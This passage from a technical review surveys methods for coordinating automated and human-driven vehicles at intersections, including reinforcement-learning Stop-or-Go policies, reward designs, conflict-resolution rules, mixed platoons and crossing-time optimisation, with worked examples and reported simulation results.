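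Every half second, each controlled vehicle receives the speeds of a few other vehicles and their distances from the intersection. These are the first and last vehicles of its own chain and, in each other lane, the last vehicle of the half-chain and the first and last vehicles of the next chain. This is enough to work out when an uncontrolled group will have cleared the intersection and when another leader could stop the lane behind it.

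The policy earned one point for each vehicle that left the simulated roads and lost five points for each collision. After each batch of simulated runs, the training method made the choices that had led to higher scores more likely. Yan and Wu gave no points for waiting, taking turns or crossing in groups.

They compared the trained policies with several ways of running the same intersections when all drivers were human:

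- *Oracle*, a signal whose green times they tuned by repeated trials for each traffic level, served as the optimum.
- Equal-phase, a signal with 25 seconds of green for each direction, used the same times at every traffic level.
- MaxPressure, a signal that adapts to the traffic, had a minimum green time that they tuned for each road layout.
- Priority gave one road the right of way, much like a stop sign on the other, and served as a lower bound in heavy traffic.

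Yan and Wu removed yellow time and all-red pauses from all the signals to make the comparison fairer, since controlled vehicles don't have to pause between groups. Real signals lose several seconds at each change, so the trained policies were compared with signals that were better than real ones.

The controlled vehicles learned to let groups from each road cross in turn, as at a traffic signal. In one run with 33% of vehicles controlled, 1,000 vehicles an hour arrived eastbound and 700 northbound, and the eastbound groups were larger. Throughput came close to the *Oracle* signal's when 33% to 50% of vehicles were controlled. Policies trained on two intersections also worked on a grid of nine without further training. Their throughput was somewhat below the optimum, but Yan and Wu report that they still outperformed the baselines.

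In *Unified Automatic Control of Vehicular Systems with Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Kreidieh and colleagues (2022) applied a similar method to six kinds of road system and again saw signal-like behaviour. They don't expect such policies to transfer from simulation to real traffic in the near future.

The even spacing of Yan and Wu's controlled vehicles probably helped. At 33% penetration, no more than two human drivers could be ahead of the first leader. Both lanes of a two-way intersection were therefore certain to have a leader by the time two vehicles had left each lane. With the same share of controlled vehicles in random order, the chance of this would be only about 50%. Results for regularly spaced vehicles may therefore be too optimistic for real traffic at the same penetration rate.

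### Why 33% beat 100%

Throughput on the two-way intersections was highest when 33% of vehicles were controlled, and lower at 10%, 15%, 50% and 100%. Yan and Wu believe that lower shares leave too few controlled vehicles to manage the traffic, and that higher shares make training harder. In heavy traffic, controlling every vehicle means coordinating about 30 at once.

If controlled vehicles can do anything that human drivers can, any worse performance at 100% penetration than at 33% must be at least partly a training problem. A policy for 100% penetration could copy the 33% result by having two of every three vehicles follow the one ahead, so the best possible policy at 100% would be at least as good as the best at 33%.

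But Yan and Wu's controlled vehicles accelerate at no more than 1.5 m/s², compared with 2.6 m/s² for the human drivers. From rest, a controlled vehicle takes 5.2 seconds to cover 20 metres, while a human-driven one takes 3.9. Traffic made up entirely of controlled vehicles might therefore clear the intersection more slowly, even with perfect coordination. The effect is probably smaller than these times suggest, because a human driver behind a slower vehicle can't use the extra acceleration either.

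On the four-way intersection, traffic flowed clearly better at 50% penetration than at 33%. Yan and Wu attribute this to the need to coordinate more lanes. If weak acceleration were the main influence, the higher rate should have done worse there too, unless the benefit of having more leaders outweighed that effect.

Other experiments found no disadvantage to full control. In *Flow* (2017), automating one of 14 vehicles at an intersection without signals raised the average speed by half, and automating all 14 nearly tripled it, from 5 to 14 metres per second. Coordination may have been easier to learn with only 14 vehicles. At one of the real intersections simulated by Wang and colleagues, waiting times kept falling as the share of controlled vehicles rose from 20% to 100%. Their controlled vehicles accelerate at 2.6 m/s² and choose only between Stop and Go, so this result fits both explanations.

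Wang and colleagues also criticise Yan and Wu's reward. When the intersection jams, vehicles that have already crossed it are still leaving the simulated roads, so the policy keeps earning points for a while. This makes it harder to learn which decisions caused the jam.

Harder training is probably the main reason for the drop, but Yan and Wu's results can't rule out slower acceleration as a cause. Repeating the test with equal acceleration limits would separate the two effects. Either way, the result doesn't show that 33% is the ideal share of controlled vehicles.

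### Gathering human drivers into platoons

A controlled vehicle can also gather the drivers behind it into a mixed platoon while they are all still moving, so that the group crosses without stopping. *Mixed platoon control of automated and human-driven vehicles at a signalized intersection* (2020) uses the notation "1 + n" for one controlled leader and n human followers. *Addressing Mixed Traffic Through Platooning of Vehicles* (Malikopoulos, 2023) proposes using these platoons at intersections without signals.

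To form a platoon, the leader has to slow down. In Malikopoulos's model, a human driver who is far behind keeps a steady speed, and starts to match the leader's speed on coming close enough. Suppose the driver is $\delta$ metres too far back to start following, and the leader brakes at a constant rate $u$. The driver catches up after

$$\tau = \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{u}}$$

If both vehicles are travelling at 15 metres per second and $\delta$ is 20 metres, gentle braking at 0.4 m/s² takes 10 seconds and 130 metres of road, and slows the leader to 11 metres per second. Braking at 1.6 m/s² takes only 5 seconds and 55 metres, but slows the leader to 7 metres per second. The human driver then needs a little more time to react and settle at the new speed.

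With several followers, the extra distances add up. At 5% penetration, the average leader has 19 followers. If each of them had 20 metres to make up, the leader would have to fall back by 380 metres. Slowing steadily from 15 to 5 metres per second, it would need 76 seconds and 760 metres of road. Gathering a whole chain is therefore practical only when the chain is short or its vehicles are already close together.

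Once the platoons have formed, the controller schedules each one as a unit. Each leader calculates the earliest time it can cross safely. A roadside coordinator then estimates when the last vehicle of the leader's platoon will clear the intersection, and sends this time to the next leader that enters the control zone.

The schedule depends on predicting how the human drivers at the back of the platoon will drive. Malikopoulos assumes that they follow a fixed car-following formula on a single lane, and leaves methods that don't depend on the formula to future research. *Optimization-Based Coordination of Mixed Traffic at Unsignalized Intersections Based on Platooning Strategy* (Faris, Falcone and Sjöberg, 2022) found in simulation that the choice of prediction strongly affected the results. When drivers departed from the expected behaviour, assuming that they would keep a constant speed gave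 more consistent results than a car-following formula.

*Coordination of Mixed Platoons and Eco-Driving Strategy for a Signal-Free Intersection* (Jiang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the human-driven vehicles have driver-assistance systems, which make the followers more predictable. The results therefore don't carry over directly to cars without them.

### Drivers who change lanes

A stopped vehicle can hold back the drivers behind it only if they don't go around it. Chen and colleagues assume that nobody overtakes. Yan and Wu use single-lane roads, where drivers have no other lane to move into. On a road with several lanes, a driver behind a stopped controlled vehicle can move into a lane without one and drive on into the intersection.

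Wang and colleagues acknowledge that when few vehicles in their system are controlled, human drivers can get around them by changing lanes often, which can cause congestion and deadlock. These drivers may simply be passing a stopped car because the road beside it is open, without trying to defeat the controller.

Lane changes also undo the advantage of holding a leader at the entrance. If nobody changes lanes, the human drivers ahead of a lane's first controlled vehicle eventually leave, and the controller can then hold the lane. But if drivers from held lanes keep moving into that lane ahead of the controlled vehicle, it may stay uncontrolled for much longer.

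In *Learning to Change*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) let controlled vehicles change lanes too. Each one checks whether the lanes to its left and right already contain a controlled vehicle. In one example, two controlled vehicles block two southbound lanes at the entrance while other southbound lanes are open. A third arrives and moves into the open lane on its left to block it.

When 40% of vehicles were controlled, the share of lanes without a controlled vehicle fell faster with this method than with the earlier one. Average waiting times were 18% to 39% shorter at the four simulated intersections. The lane changes may not explain the whole gain, because the new policy also learned how hard to brake after a Stop decision.

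*Learning to Change* suggests that lane changes matter less at higher penetration, when most lanes already have a controlled vehicle. The results only partly support this. At 70% penetration, two intersections showed no improvement over the earlier method, but waiting times at the other two were still 27% and 46% shorter.

Many systems still don't use lane changes in this way. *Optimizing Efficiency of Mixed Traffic through Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds 444 traffic scenarios from real road layouts, but its policy controls only acceleration and leaves lane changes to SUMO's standard rules. Even a policy that controls lane changes needs enough controlled vehicles to cover every lane, and a controlled vehicle that arrives after the queue has formed may be unable to reach the front of an open lane.

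## Learning when each controlled vehicle should stop or go

A controlled vehicle at the front of a lane can hold back the drivers behind it, but the controller must decide when it stops and goes. Yan and Wu used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to make these decisions by trial and error. At each step, the program receives a description of the situation (the observation), chooses an action and gets back a score (the reward). Training adjusts the program to get more reward over time. This method doesn't need examples of correct decisions, which would be hard to find because human drivers rarely hold up traffic to help everyone else.

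Wang and colleagues moved from single-lane roads to four real intersections in Colorado Springs with 16 to 21 incoming lanes, and reconstructed the traffic from the city's counts of turning vehicles. Most later work on learned Stop-or-Go control builds on their design.

### Ninety-seven numbers, two actions

Once a second, each controlled vehicle in the 30-metre control zone feeds an observation into the policy, which answers Stop or Go. The observation is a list of 97 numbers:

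| Observation | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Queue length of each of the eight streams | 8 |
| Average waiting time in each stream | 8 |
| Occupancy map of each stream's path, in ten segments | 80 |
| The vehicle's own distance from the entrance | 1 |

The occupancy maps describe the inside of the intersection. Wang and colleagues divide each stream's path across it into ten equal segments and mark a segment 1 if it contains a vehicle and 0 if it doesn't. Each controlled vehicle detects occupancy with its own sensors and gets queue lengths and waiting times through radio messages between controlled vehicles.

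The list has the same length however many lanes an intersection has, so one policy can work for different layouts. At a three-way intersection, Wang and colleagues set the numbers for the missing streams to zero, and the policy worked without further training. But the list doesn't show which lane a queue is in or how fast the vehicles inside the intersection are moving.

### What the reward encourages

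After each decision, the vehicle receives the reward

$$r = r_L + p_c, \qquad r_L = \begin{cases} +w & \text{if the action is Go} \\ -w & \text{if the action is Stop} \end{cases} \qquad p_c = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if there is a conflict} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $w$ is the average waiting time in the vehicle's own stream one step later, divided by 200 seconds. The longer a stream has waited, the larger the reward for Go and the penalty for Stop. When nobody is waiting, the two actions receive almost the same reward unless there is a conflict.

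A conflicting Go scores $w - 1$ and a Stop scores $-w$, so the Stop scores higher as long as $w$ is below 0.5, which corresponds to a wait of 100 seconds. When a stream has waited longer than that, a conflicting Go earns the higher immediate reward, so Wang and colleagues can't rely on the penalty alone to prevent conflicts.

The policy also has to consider later rewards. It is a neural network, $q$, that estimates the total future reward of each action, and it chooses the action with the higher estimate. Training reduces the squared error

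$$\left(r + \gamma\,\bar{q}(o', a^*) - q(o, a)\right)^2$$

where $o$ and $a$ are the observation and the action, $o'$ is the next observation, and $a^*$ is the action that the network rates highest there. An accurate estimate for the action taken should equal the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99, so a reward one minute away counts a little over half as much as an immediate one. The bar marks an older copy of the network, which the program updates only now and then to keep the target steady.

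A single network learns from the experience of all controlled vehicles. Training takes about 48 hours on a desktop computer. Each vehicle then uses its own copy of the network to decide whether to stop or go.

### One vehicle's decision

Suppose a controlled vehicle is standing at the front of the northbound straight stream with three human-driven vehicles behind it. Vehicles in this stream have waited 40 seconds on average. In the eastbound straight stream, the average wait is 25 seconds and the queue is shorter. A human-driven eastbound car is still crossing, in the seventh segment of its path.

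The network estimates a future reward of 0.6 for Go and −1.1 for Stop, so the policy chooses Go. This is a mistake because the eastbound car is in the way. A fixed rule keeps the vehicle at the entrance, and the reward is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Stop would have received −0.2. Over many such results, training lowers the network's estimate for Go when a crossing path is occupied.

One second later, the eastbound car has left. The northbound vehicle chooses Go again, but so does a controlled vehicle at the front of the eastbound stream. The fixed rule lets the northbound vehicle enter because its stream has the longer wait and the longer queue. The three human drivers may follow it across. While any of them is inside the intersection, the rule keeps the eastbound vehicle waiting.

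### A fixed rule with the final say

Wang and colleagues call this rule a conflict resolution mechanism. It applies after the policy has chosen Go:

1. If a vehicle is inside the intersection on a conflicting path, the controlled vehicle must wait.
2. If controlled vehicles from conflicting streams choose Go together, the rule gives each a priority score, the average of its waiting time and queue length. The vehicle with the highest score enters and the others wait.
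3. If neither case applies, the vehicle enters.

The rule checks for human drivers already inside the intersection. It can't compare decisions with a human driver who is about to enter, because that driver doesn't send any.

To test whether the rule was necessary, Wang and colleagues trained three reinforcement learning algorithms (Rainbow DQN, PPO and SAC) with and without it. All three learned quickly with the rule, although SAC did slightly worse than the others. Without it, they failed to learn, and waiting times were still high after 500 rounds of training.

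The likely reason is that an untrained policy makes many conflicting decisions, which soon jam the intersection. In a jam, neither Stop nor Go gets vehicles moving, so the policy learns very little from the rest of the run. The rule keeps traffic flowing while the policy is still bad.

### How much the policy adds to the rule

The failure without the rule shows that learning depends on the rule, but it doesn't show how much learning improves on the rule alone. Wang and colleagues don't report a direct test, which would keep the rule and replace the learned policy with one that always chooses Go. Vehicles would then enter whenever their path was clear, with priority for long waits and long queues, which already sounds like a reasonable way to run an intersection.

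The rule reportedly overrides the trained policy in only a few percent of decisions when most vehicles are controlled. This is weak evidence that the policy improves on the rule, because the penalty teaches the policy to predict when it will be overridden. A policy that had learned only this would rarely be overridden but would move traffic no better than the rule alone. To do better, the policy has to choose Stop at useful moments when the rule would have allowed Go.

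*SIGN-MAPPO* (Fan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides some outside evidence. It presents a similar system, in which a learned policy's Go decisions pass through a set of rules, and compares it with other controllers. The simulated intersection has no signals and three lanes on each approach. Each test had 90 vehicles, half of them controlled, and lasted up to ten minutes.

| Controller | Vehicles that crossed | Average time to cross |
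|---|---|---|
| Always Go, without rules | 70.0% | 30.4 s |
| First come, first served | 92.3% | 58.2 s |
| Rule based on predicted arrival times | 100% | 97.5 s |
| Wang and colleagues' method, retrained | 92.6% | 52.9 s |
| Fan and colleagues' method | 97.5% | 35.3 s |

The times include only vehicles that crossed, which makes the first row look better than it should. Wang and colleagues' method got about as many vehicles across as first come, first served, 9% faster and without collisions. The gain is modest for a learned policy, but Fan and colleagues had adapted the method to a new intersection and may not have tuned it as carefully as their own.

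With two learned policies that lacked the method's route information and exchange of intentions, only 73% to 75% of vehicles crossed, barely more than when every controlled vehicle always chose Go.

In Fan and colleagues' system, the rules changed about 40% of the policy's choices early in training and 20% to 25% at the end. By then, vehicles executed a Go in 12% to 15% of decisions. If both figures count the same decisions, the policy chose Go about 32% to 40% of the time, and the rules changed more than half of those choices to Stop. Vehicles decide ten times a second, so one vehicle that repeatedly chooses Go while it must wait can account for many of these changes. Fan and colleagues also trained the policy to imitate the rules at first, and gradually reduced this guidance.

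The rules therefore probably provide most of the order at these intersections, and the policy improves the timing, though nobody has directly measured by how much. The rule may also limit the policy, since Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the best way to run an intersection could involve moves their rule forbids.

### Estimating queues from radio messages

Human-driven vehicles don't report their positions, so the controlled vehicles have to estimate the queues. When a controlled vehicle stops in the control zone, it divides its distance from the intersection entrance by 5 metres, the assumed length of a car plus the gap in front of it. A vehicle that stops 20 metres back therefore counts four vehicles ahead. Each stopped controlled vehicle sends its estimate, position and waiting time to the other controlled vehicles, which combine the reports for each stream.

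Nobody counts the human drivers behind the last controlled vehicle. If a queue has $n$ vehicles and each has an independent probability $p$ of being controlled, the last controlled vehicle has on average

$$n - \frac{1-(1-p)^n}{p}$$

vehicles ahead of it, counting zero when the queue has no controlled vehicle. For a queue of six, this gives 0.7 vehicles at 5% penetration, 2.3 at 20%, 4.3 at 60% and 5 at 100%. At 5% penetration, about three in four such queues contain no controlled vehicle and appear empty. The policy then has little reason to hold other streams back for them.

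Other errors remain even when a large share of vehicles follow the controller. The control zone has room for only about six cars per lane, so a queue of 15 looks much like a queue of six. Long vehicles cause the opposite error, because a 16.5-metre lorry takes up the space of more than three cars.

Radio messages can also get lost. Wang and colleagues simulated two kinds of network with 60% of vehicles controlled. In the long-range network, vehicles up to 150 metres apart communicate directly. In the short-range network, each transmission reaches only 50 metres, so a message may need three hops: from a vehicle to the leader of its group, from that leader to another group's leader, and from there to the receiver. If each hop fails with probability $e$, a message that needs $h$ hops arrives with probability

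$$(1-e)^h$$

If each hop loses 20% of messages, 80% arrive after one hop but only 51% after three. With three hops, the queue estimates were off by more than 20%. Waiting times rose as the estimates got worse, but Wang and colleagues still consider the results acceptable and credit the reward and the override rule. If the rule accounts for much of the performance, it makes sense that poor observations do limited harm.

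These tests assume that each link fails independently, so a vehicle that misses one message will often receive the next. A lorry that blocks a link for ten seconds would be a harder test.

The tests also omit the most dangerous loss, which is losing information about which other vehicles have chosen Go. The override rule requires this information, but the listed messages contain positions, waiting times and queue lengths. If two vehicles on crossing paths both choose Go and neither learns of the other's choice, both may enter the intersection.

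Fan and colleagues tested what happens when messages between vehicles are lost. Their vehicles send their intentions in separate messages, and each vehicle keeps the last one it received from every other vehicle. Losing up to half of these messages had little effect, probably because vehicles send new ones every tenth of a second. When vehicles didn't exchange intentions at all, the share that crossed the intersection fell from 97.5% to 90.8%, and the collision rate rose from 0.10% to 1.22%.

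### Penalties for danger and for unequal queues

Wang and colleagues' reward penalises conflicts but not near misses. It also considers only the waiting time in the vehicle's own stream, so a busy stream can keep going while a quiet one waits. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (Islam and Li, 2025) adds a reward term for each problem and keeps the override rule.

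The first addition is a threat score for each stream $k$ at intersection $j$:

$$T_k = \min\left(\frac{1}{Z_j}\sum_{p \in C(k)}\ \sum_{c=1}^{C_0} w_c\, G(j,p,c),\ 1\right)$$

$C(k)$ is the set of paths that conflict with stream $k$, and $G(j,p,c)$ is the number of vehicles in cell $c$ of path $p$. The sum covers the $C_0$ cells where vehicles are about to enter the shared space. Islam and Li use three cells, give each a weight $w_c$ of 1, and set $Z_j$ to 5. The score is the number of vehicles about to cross the stream's path, divided by five and capped at 1. With two such vehicles, it is 0.4. The count includes human-driven vehicles, so the score can reflect the threat from a driver who sends no messages.

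The second addition is the variance of the queue lengths across the eight streams:

$$r_{\text{parity}} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}(q_i - \mu)^2$$

where $q_i$ is the normalised queue length of stream $i$ and $\mu$ is the average of all eight. The penalty is zero when all queues are equal, and grows when one becomes much longer than the rest. The complete reward is

$$R = r_{\text{ego}} - 0.2\,r_{\text{parity}} - 0.5\,r_{\text{threat}}$$

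with a further −1 if the rule overrides a Go. As in the earlier reward, $r_{\text{ego}}$ is the normalised waiting time, positive for Go and negative for Stop. The threat term equals $T_k$ for a Go and zero for a Stop. A Go with a threat score of 0.4 costs 0.2 even if nothing happens, so the policy receives a graded warning before it reaches a conflict.

The weights make the queue penalty small. If normalised queues lie between 0 and 1, their variance can't exceed 0.25, so the penalty is at most 0.05 per decision, a tenth of the largest threat penalty. The penalty depends on the state of the queues, so a vehicle's choice of Stop or Go affects it only by changing later queues. But over a long run, with a discount factor of 0.99, a constant penalty of 0.05 per step adds up to a discounted total of about 5.

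Compared with Wang and colleagues' method at 90% penetration, the new reward reduced both the longest starvation and the share of overridden Go decisions by more than 60%. Islam and Li attribute the first improvement to the queue penalty and the second to the threat score. But they tested both additions together, so the results don't show the effect of each. Fewer conflicts could also shorten starvation by preventing jams.

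### Other learned policies

Some similar studies still use traffic signals. *Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments* (Sekar and Nezamoddini, 2025) uses a graph network and reinforcement learning to set a signal's green times in mixed traffic. In *Large-Scale Mixed-Traffic and Intersection Control using Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), controlled vehicles manage some of the 14 intersections in a network and signals manage the others.

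*Origin-Destination Pattern Effects* (2025) covers intersections without signals. It keeps the Stop-or-Go design but replaces each ten-segment map in the observation with a single number that shows whether vehicles from that direction occupy the intersection.

**Graph networks.** A graph shows which vehicles are in each other's way more directly than a fixed list of numbers, because it represents each vehicle as a point and links those whose paths cross. *Automatic Intersection Management in Mixed Traffic Using Reinforcement Learning* (Klimke, Völz and Buchholz, 2023) uses such a graph on a central server that sets the acceleration of every automated vehicle. Because a human driver's route is unknown, the server links that driver to every vehicle that might be in the way, then removes the unnecessary links once the driver is a quarter of the way through the intersection.

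Their first reward gave equal weight to the speeds of automated and human-driven vehicles. Automated vehicles on the major road unexpectedly learned to stop far back so that human drivers from the minor road could cross an empty intersection. This badly disrupted traffic on the major road whenever a human driver appeared on the minor one, so the researchers added a penalty that grows the farther a leading vehicle stops from the entrance.

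The trained planner raised throughput almost steadily as the share of automated vehicles increased. A first-in, first-out rule sometimes lowered throughput slightly in heavy traffic at shares as low as 20%. The evidence for learning is clearer in this comparison than in the one with Wang and colleagues' method.

Fan and colleagues add a second network that predicts what each human driver will do. It uses up to three seconds of the driver's speed, braking and hesitation to estimate the probability that the driver will enter the intersection within a second. In a test with 820 short recordings from the simulation, it detected 89% of the entries. Its reported accuracy also implies about 170 false alarms and 144 correct warnings, so it raised false alarms far more often than it missed entries.

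The predictions still helped when 65% of human drivers were hesitant. Removing the predictions increased the average crossing time from 43.9 to 49.9 seconds. Unlike Wang and colleagues' vehicles, the system needs a roadside unit to observe the human-driven vehicles and broadcast their positions.

**Camera images.** A policy that can work from images may not need radio messages or exact positions. In *Mixed Traffic Control and Coordination from Pixels*, Villarreal, Poudel and colleagues (2023) trained policies on bird's-eye images of 84 by 84 pixels. At their simulated intersection, the image covers 50 by 50 metres, so a car is about eight pixels long. The policy controlled 20% of the vehicles on the major road and none on the minor road, where queues formed because drivers couldn't find gaps. Across several kinds of road, they report results competitive with policies that received exact positions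 and speeds. However, their images come from the simulator, and a real system would have to assemble a clean overhead view from cameras.

*Heterogeneous Mixed Traffic Control and Coordination* (Islam, Li and colleagues, 2024) keeps the Stop-or-Go design and adds pickups, vans, trucks and semi-trailers to the human-driven traffic. The semi-trailers are more than three times as long as a car and accelerate less than half as quickly, so they take much longer to clear the intersection. Waiting times fell as the penetration rate rose, but part of the improvement may come from having fewer semi-trailers. All controlled vehicles are passenger cars, and at the highest penetration rates they replace some of the larger vehicles. Semi-trailers make up 11% of traffic at 10% penetration and only 3.7% at 90%.

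A planner can also coordinate these vehicles by predicting how traffic will develop under different crossing orders and picking the most efficient one. In *Real-World Evaluation of two Cooperative Intersection Management Approaches*, Klimke, Mertens and colleagues (2024) compared such a planner with a learned, graph-based policy. They simulated groups of up to eight vehicles, half of them automated, at a T-junction without signals. The planner avoided more stops on the minor road but left smaller safety margins. In 26.7% of its scenarios, one vehicle entered a shared area less than a second after another had left, compared with 19.6% for the learned policy and 18.5% without cooperation. Klimke and colleagues suspect that the learned policy was at a disadvantage because they had trained it in continuous traffic and tested it on isolated groups.

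## Scheduling crossings around predicted human driving

A controller can work out a timetable for crossings rather than learn when to stop and go. It predicts when each human-driven vehicle will reach the intersection, chooses a crossing order, and computes speeds that bring the controlled vehicles to the entrance on schedule. But human drivers may not arrive when predicted.

### The timetable as an optimisation problem

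Let $t_i$ be the time at which vehicle $i$ enters the intersection. In a simple version of the problem, the controller looks for the entry times that minimise

$$\sum_{i \in C} (t_i - e_i)$$

where $C$ is the set of controlled vehicles and $e_i$ is the earliest time vehicle $i$ can arrive within its speed and acceleration limits. This cost is the total delay of the controlled vehicles. The entry times must satisfy four conditions:

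$$\begin{aligned}
t_i &\ge e_i && \text{for every controlled vehicle } i\\
t_i &\ge t_j + f && \text{if controlled vehicle } i \text{ is behind } j \text{ in its lane}\\
|t_i - t_j| &\ge h && \text{if } i \text{ and } j \text{ have conflicting paths and at least one is controlled}\\
t_k &= \hat{t}_k && \text{for every human-driven vehicle } k \text{ with no controlled vehicle ahead}
\end{aligned}$$

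Here $f$ and $h$ are minimum time gaps, and $\hat{t}_k$ is a prediction of $t_k$, which the controller can't change because the driver decides it. A human driver behind a controlled vehicle will follow it, so many planners schedule the two as one unit.

| Quantity | Controlled vehicle | Human-driven vehicle with no controlled vehicle ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Entry time | the controller chooses it | fixed at the predicted value |
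| Speed on the approach | the controller chooses it, within limits | fixed at the predicted value |
| Place in the crossing order | the controller chooses it | follows from the predicted entry time |

The third condition makes the problem hard, because each conflicting pair involves a choice of who goes first. Planners write this choice as a variable $r_{ij}$ that is 1 if $i$ goes first and 0 if $j$ does:

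$$t_j - t_i \ge h - M(1 - r_{ij}), \qquad t_i - t_j \ge h - M r_{ij}$$

$M$ is a very large number that switches off whichever condition doesn't apply. Vehicles in the same lane can't overtake each other, but 20 vehicles, five in each of four lanes, can cross in about 11.7 billion different orders.

Other versions minimise a different quantity, such as energy consumption (Zhang and Cassandras, 2018). *A Spatial-Domain Coordinated Control Method for CAVs at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) plans in steps of distance instead of time. The time when a vehicle reaches a given point then becomes a variable, which makes it easier to require a time gap there.

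### A driver who arrives within a window

Suppose two controlled cars and one human-driven car are approaching an intersection on paths that all conflict. Car A, which is northbound, can arrive at second 6 at the earliest, and Car B, which is westbound and turning left, at second 7. Vehicles must enter at least 2 seconds apart. The human-driven car is eastbound, 84 metres away, and will average between 8 and 12 metres per second for the rest of the approach.

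The driver will therefore arrive between second 7 and second 10.5. To keep 2 seconds clear of every possible arrival, neither controlled car may enter between second 5 and second 12.5. In the safest timetable, A enters at second 12.5 and B at second 14.5, for a total delay of 14 seconds.

Three seconds later, the driver has covered only 24 metres. With 60 metres left and the same range of speeds, the window has shrunk to seconds 8 to 10.5. A can now enter at second 6, while B still has to wait until second 12.5. The total delay falls to 5.5 seconds.

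A can use this opening only if it hasn't already slowed down. If it had followed the first timetable, it would have started braking at once, at about 0.8 m/s², to stop at the entrance. By second 3 it would be moving at 7.5 m/s and could no longer arrive before second 6.5, even if it accelerated at 2 m/s² up to a 10 m/s speed limit. If it had instead held its speed of 10 m/s, it would be 30 metres from the entrance at that point and could still stop gently. A good planner recomputes the timetable as vehicles approach and avoids slowing a vehicle before it has to.

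If the driver's arrival at second 10.5 had been certain from the start, the controller could have sent A at second 6 and B at second 8, with a total delay of 1 second. Uncertainty about the arrival time added the other 4.5 seconds.

The width of the window depends on the driver's distance $d$ and the range of possible average speeds:

$$W = d\left(\frac{1}{v_{\min}} - \frac{1}{v_{\max}}\right)$$

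In the example, it falls from 3.5 seconds at 84 metres to 1 second at 24 metres. If vehicles need $h$ seconds each to cross a shared area and every human-driven vehicle blocks it for another $W$ seconds, the area's capacity in vehicles per hour at penetration rate $p$ is roughly

$$\frac{3600}{h + (1-p)W}$$

| Penetration rate | Exact arrival times | Window of 1 second | Window of 3.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
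| 10% | 1,800 | 1,241 | 699 |
| 50% | 1,800 | 1,440 | 960 |
| 90% | 1,800 | 1,714 | 1,532 |

The table uses a gap of 2 seconds. The loss would be smaller if windows overlapped and larger if some leftover gaps were too short for any vehicle to use. At 50% penetration, narrowing the window from 3.5 seconds to 1 second adds as much capacity as raising penetration to about 86%.

### Reordering mixed platoons

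Frequent replanning requires fast calculation, but the exact optimisation is slow. *An Optimization-based Dynamic Reordering Heuristic for Coordination of Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (Faris, Zanon and Falcone, 2025) simplifies the problem by scheduling each mixed platoon as one long vehicle. The objective function penalises hard acceleration and deviations from a preferred speed. If a follower drops too far back, the leader's preferred speed falls to the follower's speed to keep the platoon together.

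The controller assumes that a driver who isn't braking will hold a constant speed, and that one who has started braking will keep braking as hard as possible. Each calculation treats these predictions as fixed, even though human drivers following a controlled vehicle will react to the speed the controller chooses for it. The next calculation, a tenth of a second later, can correct the error. If a human driver has no controlled vehicle ahead, all the platoons must let that driver cross first.

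The main test had three controlled and two human-driven vehicles at a four-way intersection. One human driver slowed to 23 km/h, which made it better to let the other platoons go first. The exact optimisation found a better crossing order, but its slowest step took 234 seconds on a laptop, compared with 156 seconds for a simplified version. Both switched back and forth between orders with similar objective values.

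Faris and colleagues' faster method starts from one full solution, then considers only swaps between neighbouring platoons. It finds pairs likely to come too close and compares the objective value of keeping their order with that of swapping them. In its standard form, it acts only after predicting the problem three times, so that a brief disturbance doesn't change the order. In the main test, it changed the order only twice, and its slowest step took 1.24 seconds. That is more than a hundred times faster than either optimisation, but 12 times too slow for a new plan every tenth of a second.

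A much simpler rule, which sorts platoons by distance divided by speed, took 0.06 seconds and did as well as the swapping method on speed and acceleration in this test. When a human driver with no controlled vehicle ahead joined the traffic, the simple rule gave smoother driving but fell short of the required spacing by up to 19.7 metres, compared with 12.4 metres for the swapping method.

Such shortfalls are possible because the planner penalises breaches of the spacing requirement but doesn't forbid them. Otherwise, it would have no solution when vehicles start too close together. Faris and colleagues apply the requirement from 13 metres before the shared area, so a shortfall doesn't necessarily mean that two vehicles are inside it together, but the optimisation still doesn't guarantee safety.

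More human drivers at the front made the task harder. Averaged over ten simulations, the swapping method's penalty for speed changes was about 30,000 with no such driver (a 60% penetration rate), 79,000 with one (50%) and 106,000 with three (37.5%). The simulations with no human driver at the front ran for two seconds less, which may explain part of the increase from 30,000 to 79,000.

In *Optimized Control Method for Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) use lane changes to reduce the number of groups without a controlled leader. If a lane has two controlled vehicles, one may move in front of an all-human group in the next lane and become its leader. The controller then chooses speeds by first finding the plans with the fewest points where vehicles actually conflict, then picking the one with the shortest average delay.

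This strict order can produce poor trade-offs. A plan with three conflicts and an average delay of 20 seconds would rank above one with four conflicts and a delay of 8 seconds. The model also ignores conflicts between merging vehicles. Shen and colleagues present only the equations and leave simulation to future work, so they have no results at any penetration rate.

### Priority queues for three types of vehicle

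*Unsignalized Intersection Management Strategy for Mixed Autonomy Traffic Streams* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller that gives vehicles priority in the order they arrive instead of searching through crossing orders. It considers only the front vehicle in each lane and gives the right of way to at most one vehicle per cycle.

The first version of the method covers controlled vehicles and connected human-driven vehicles. A connected vehicle sends its route to the controller and shows the driver instructions on a screen. Zhou and colleagues assume that drivers follow these instructions, so the controller has far more influence over them than over ordinary drivers. The two types get the right of way under different conditions:

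- A connected human-driven vehicle may go if its path conflicts with no vehicle that already has the right of way and no waiting vehicle with higher priority.
- A controlled vehicle may also go if its path conflicts with one vehicle that already has the right of way, but it must still respect waiting vehicles with higher priority.

A controlled vehicle gets this extra freedom because it can time its crossing precisely. It behaves as if the conflicting vehicle were ahead in its own lane. If the conflicting vehicle is 20 metres from the point where their paths cross, the controlled vehicle follows an imaginary car that is also 20 metres from that point. By keeping a normal following distance, it reaches the point after the conflicting vehicle has passed.

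A vehicle with low priority can still cross early if it doesn't obstruct any other vehicle. If a vehicle breaks down, the controller removes it from the queue and gives the vehicles in its lane the lowest priority, so the other lanes can keep moving.

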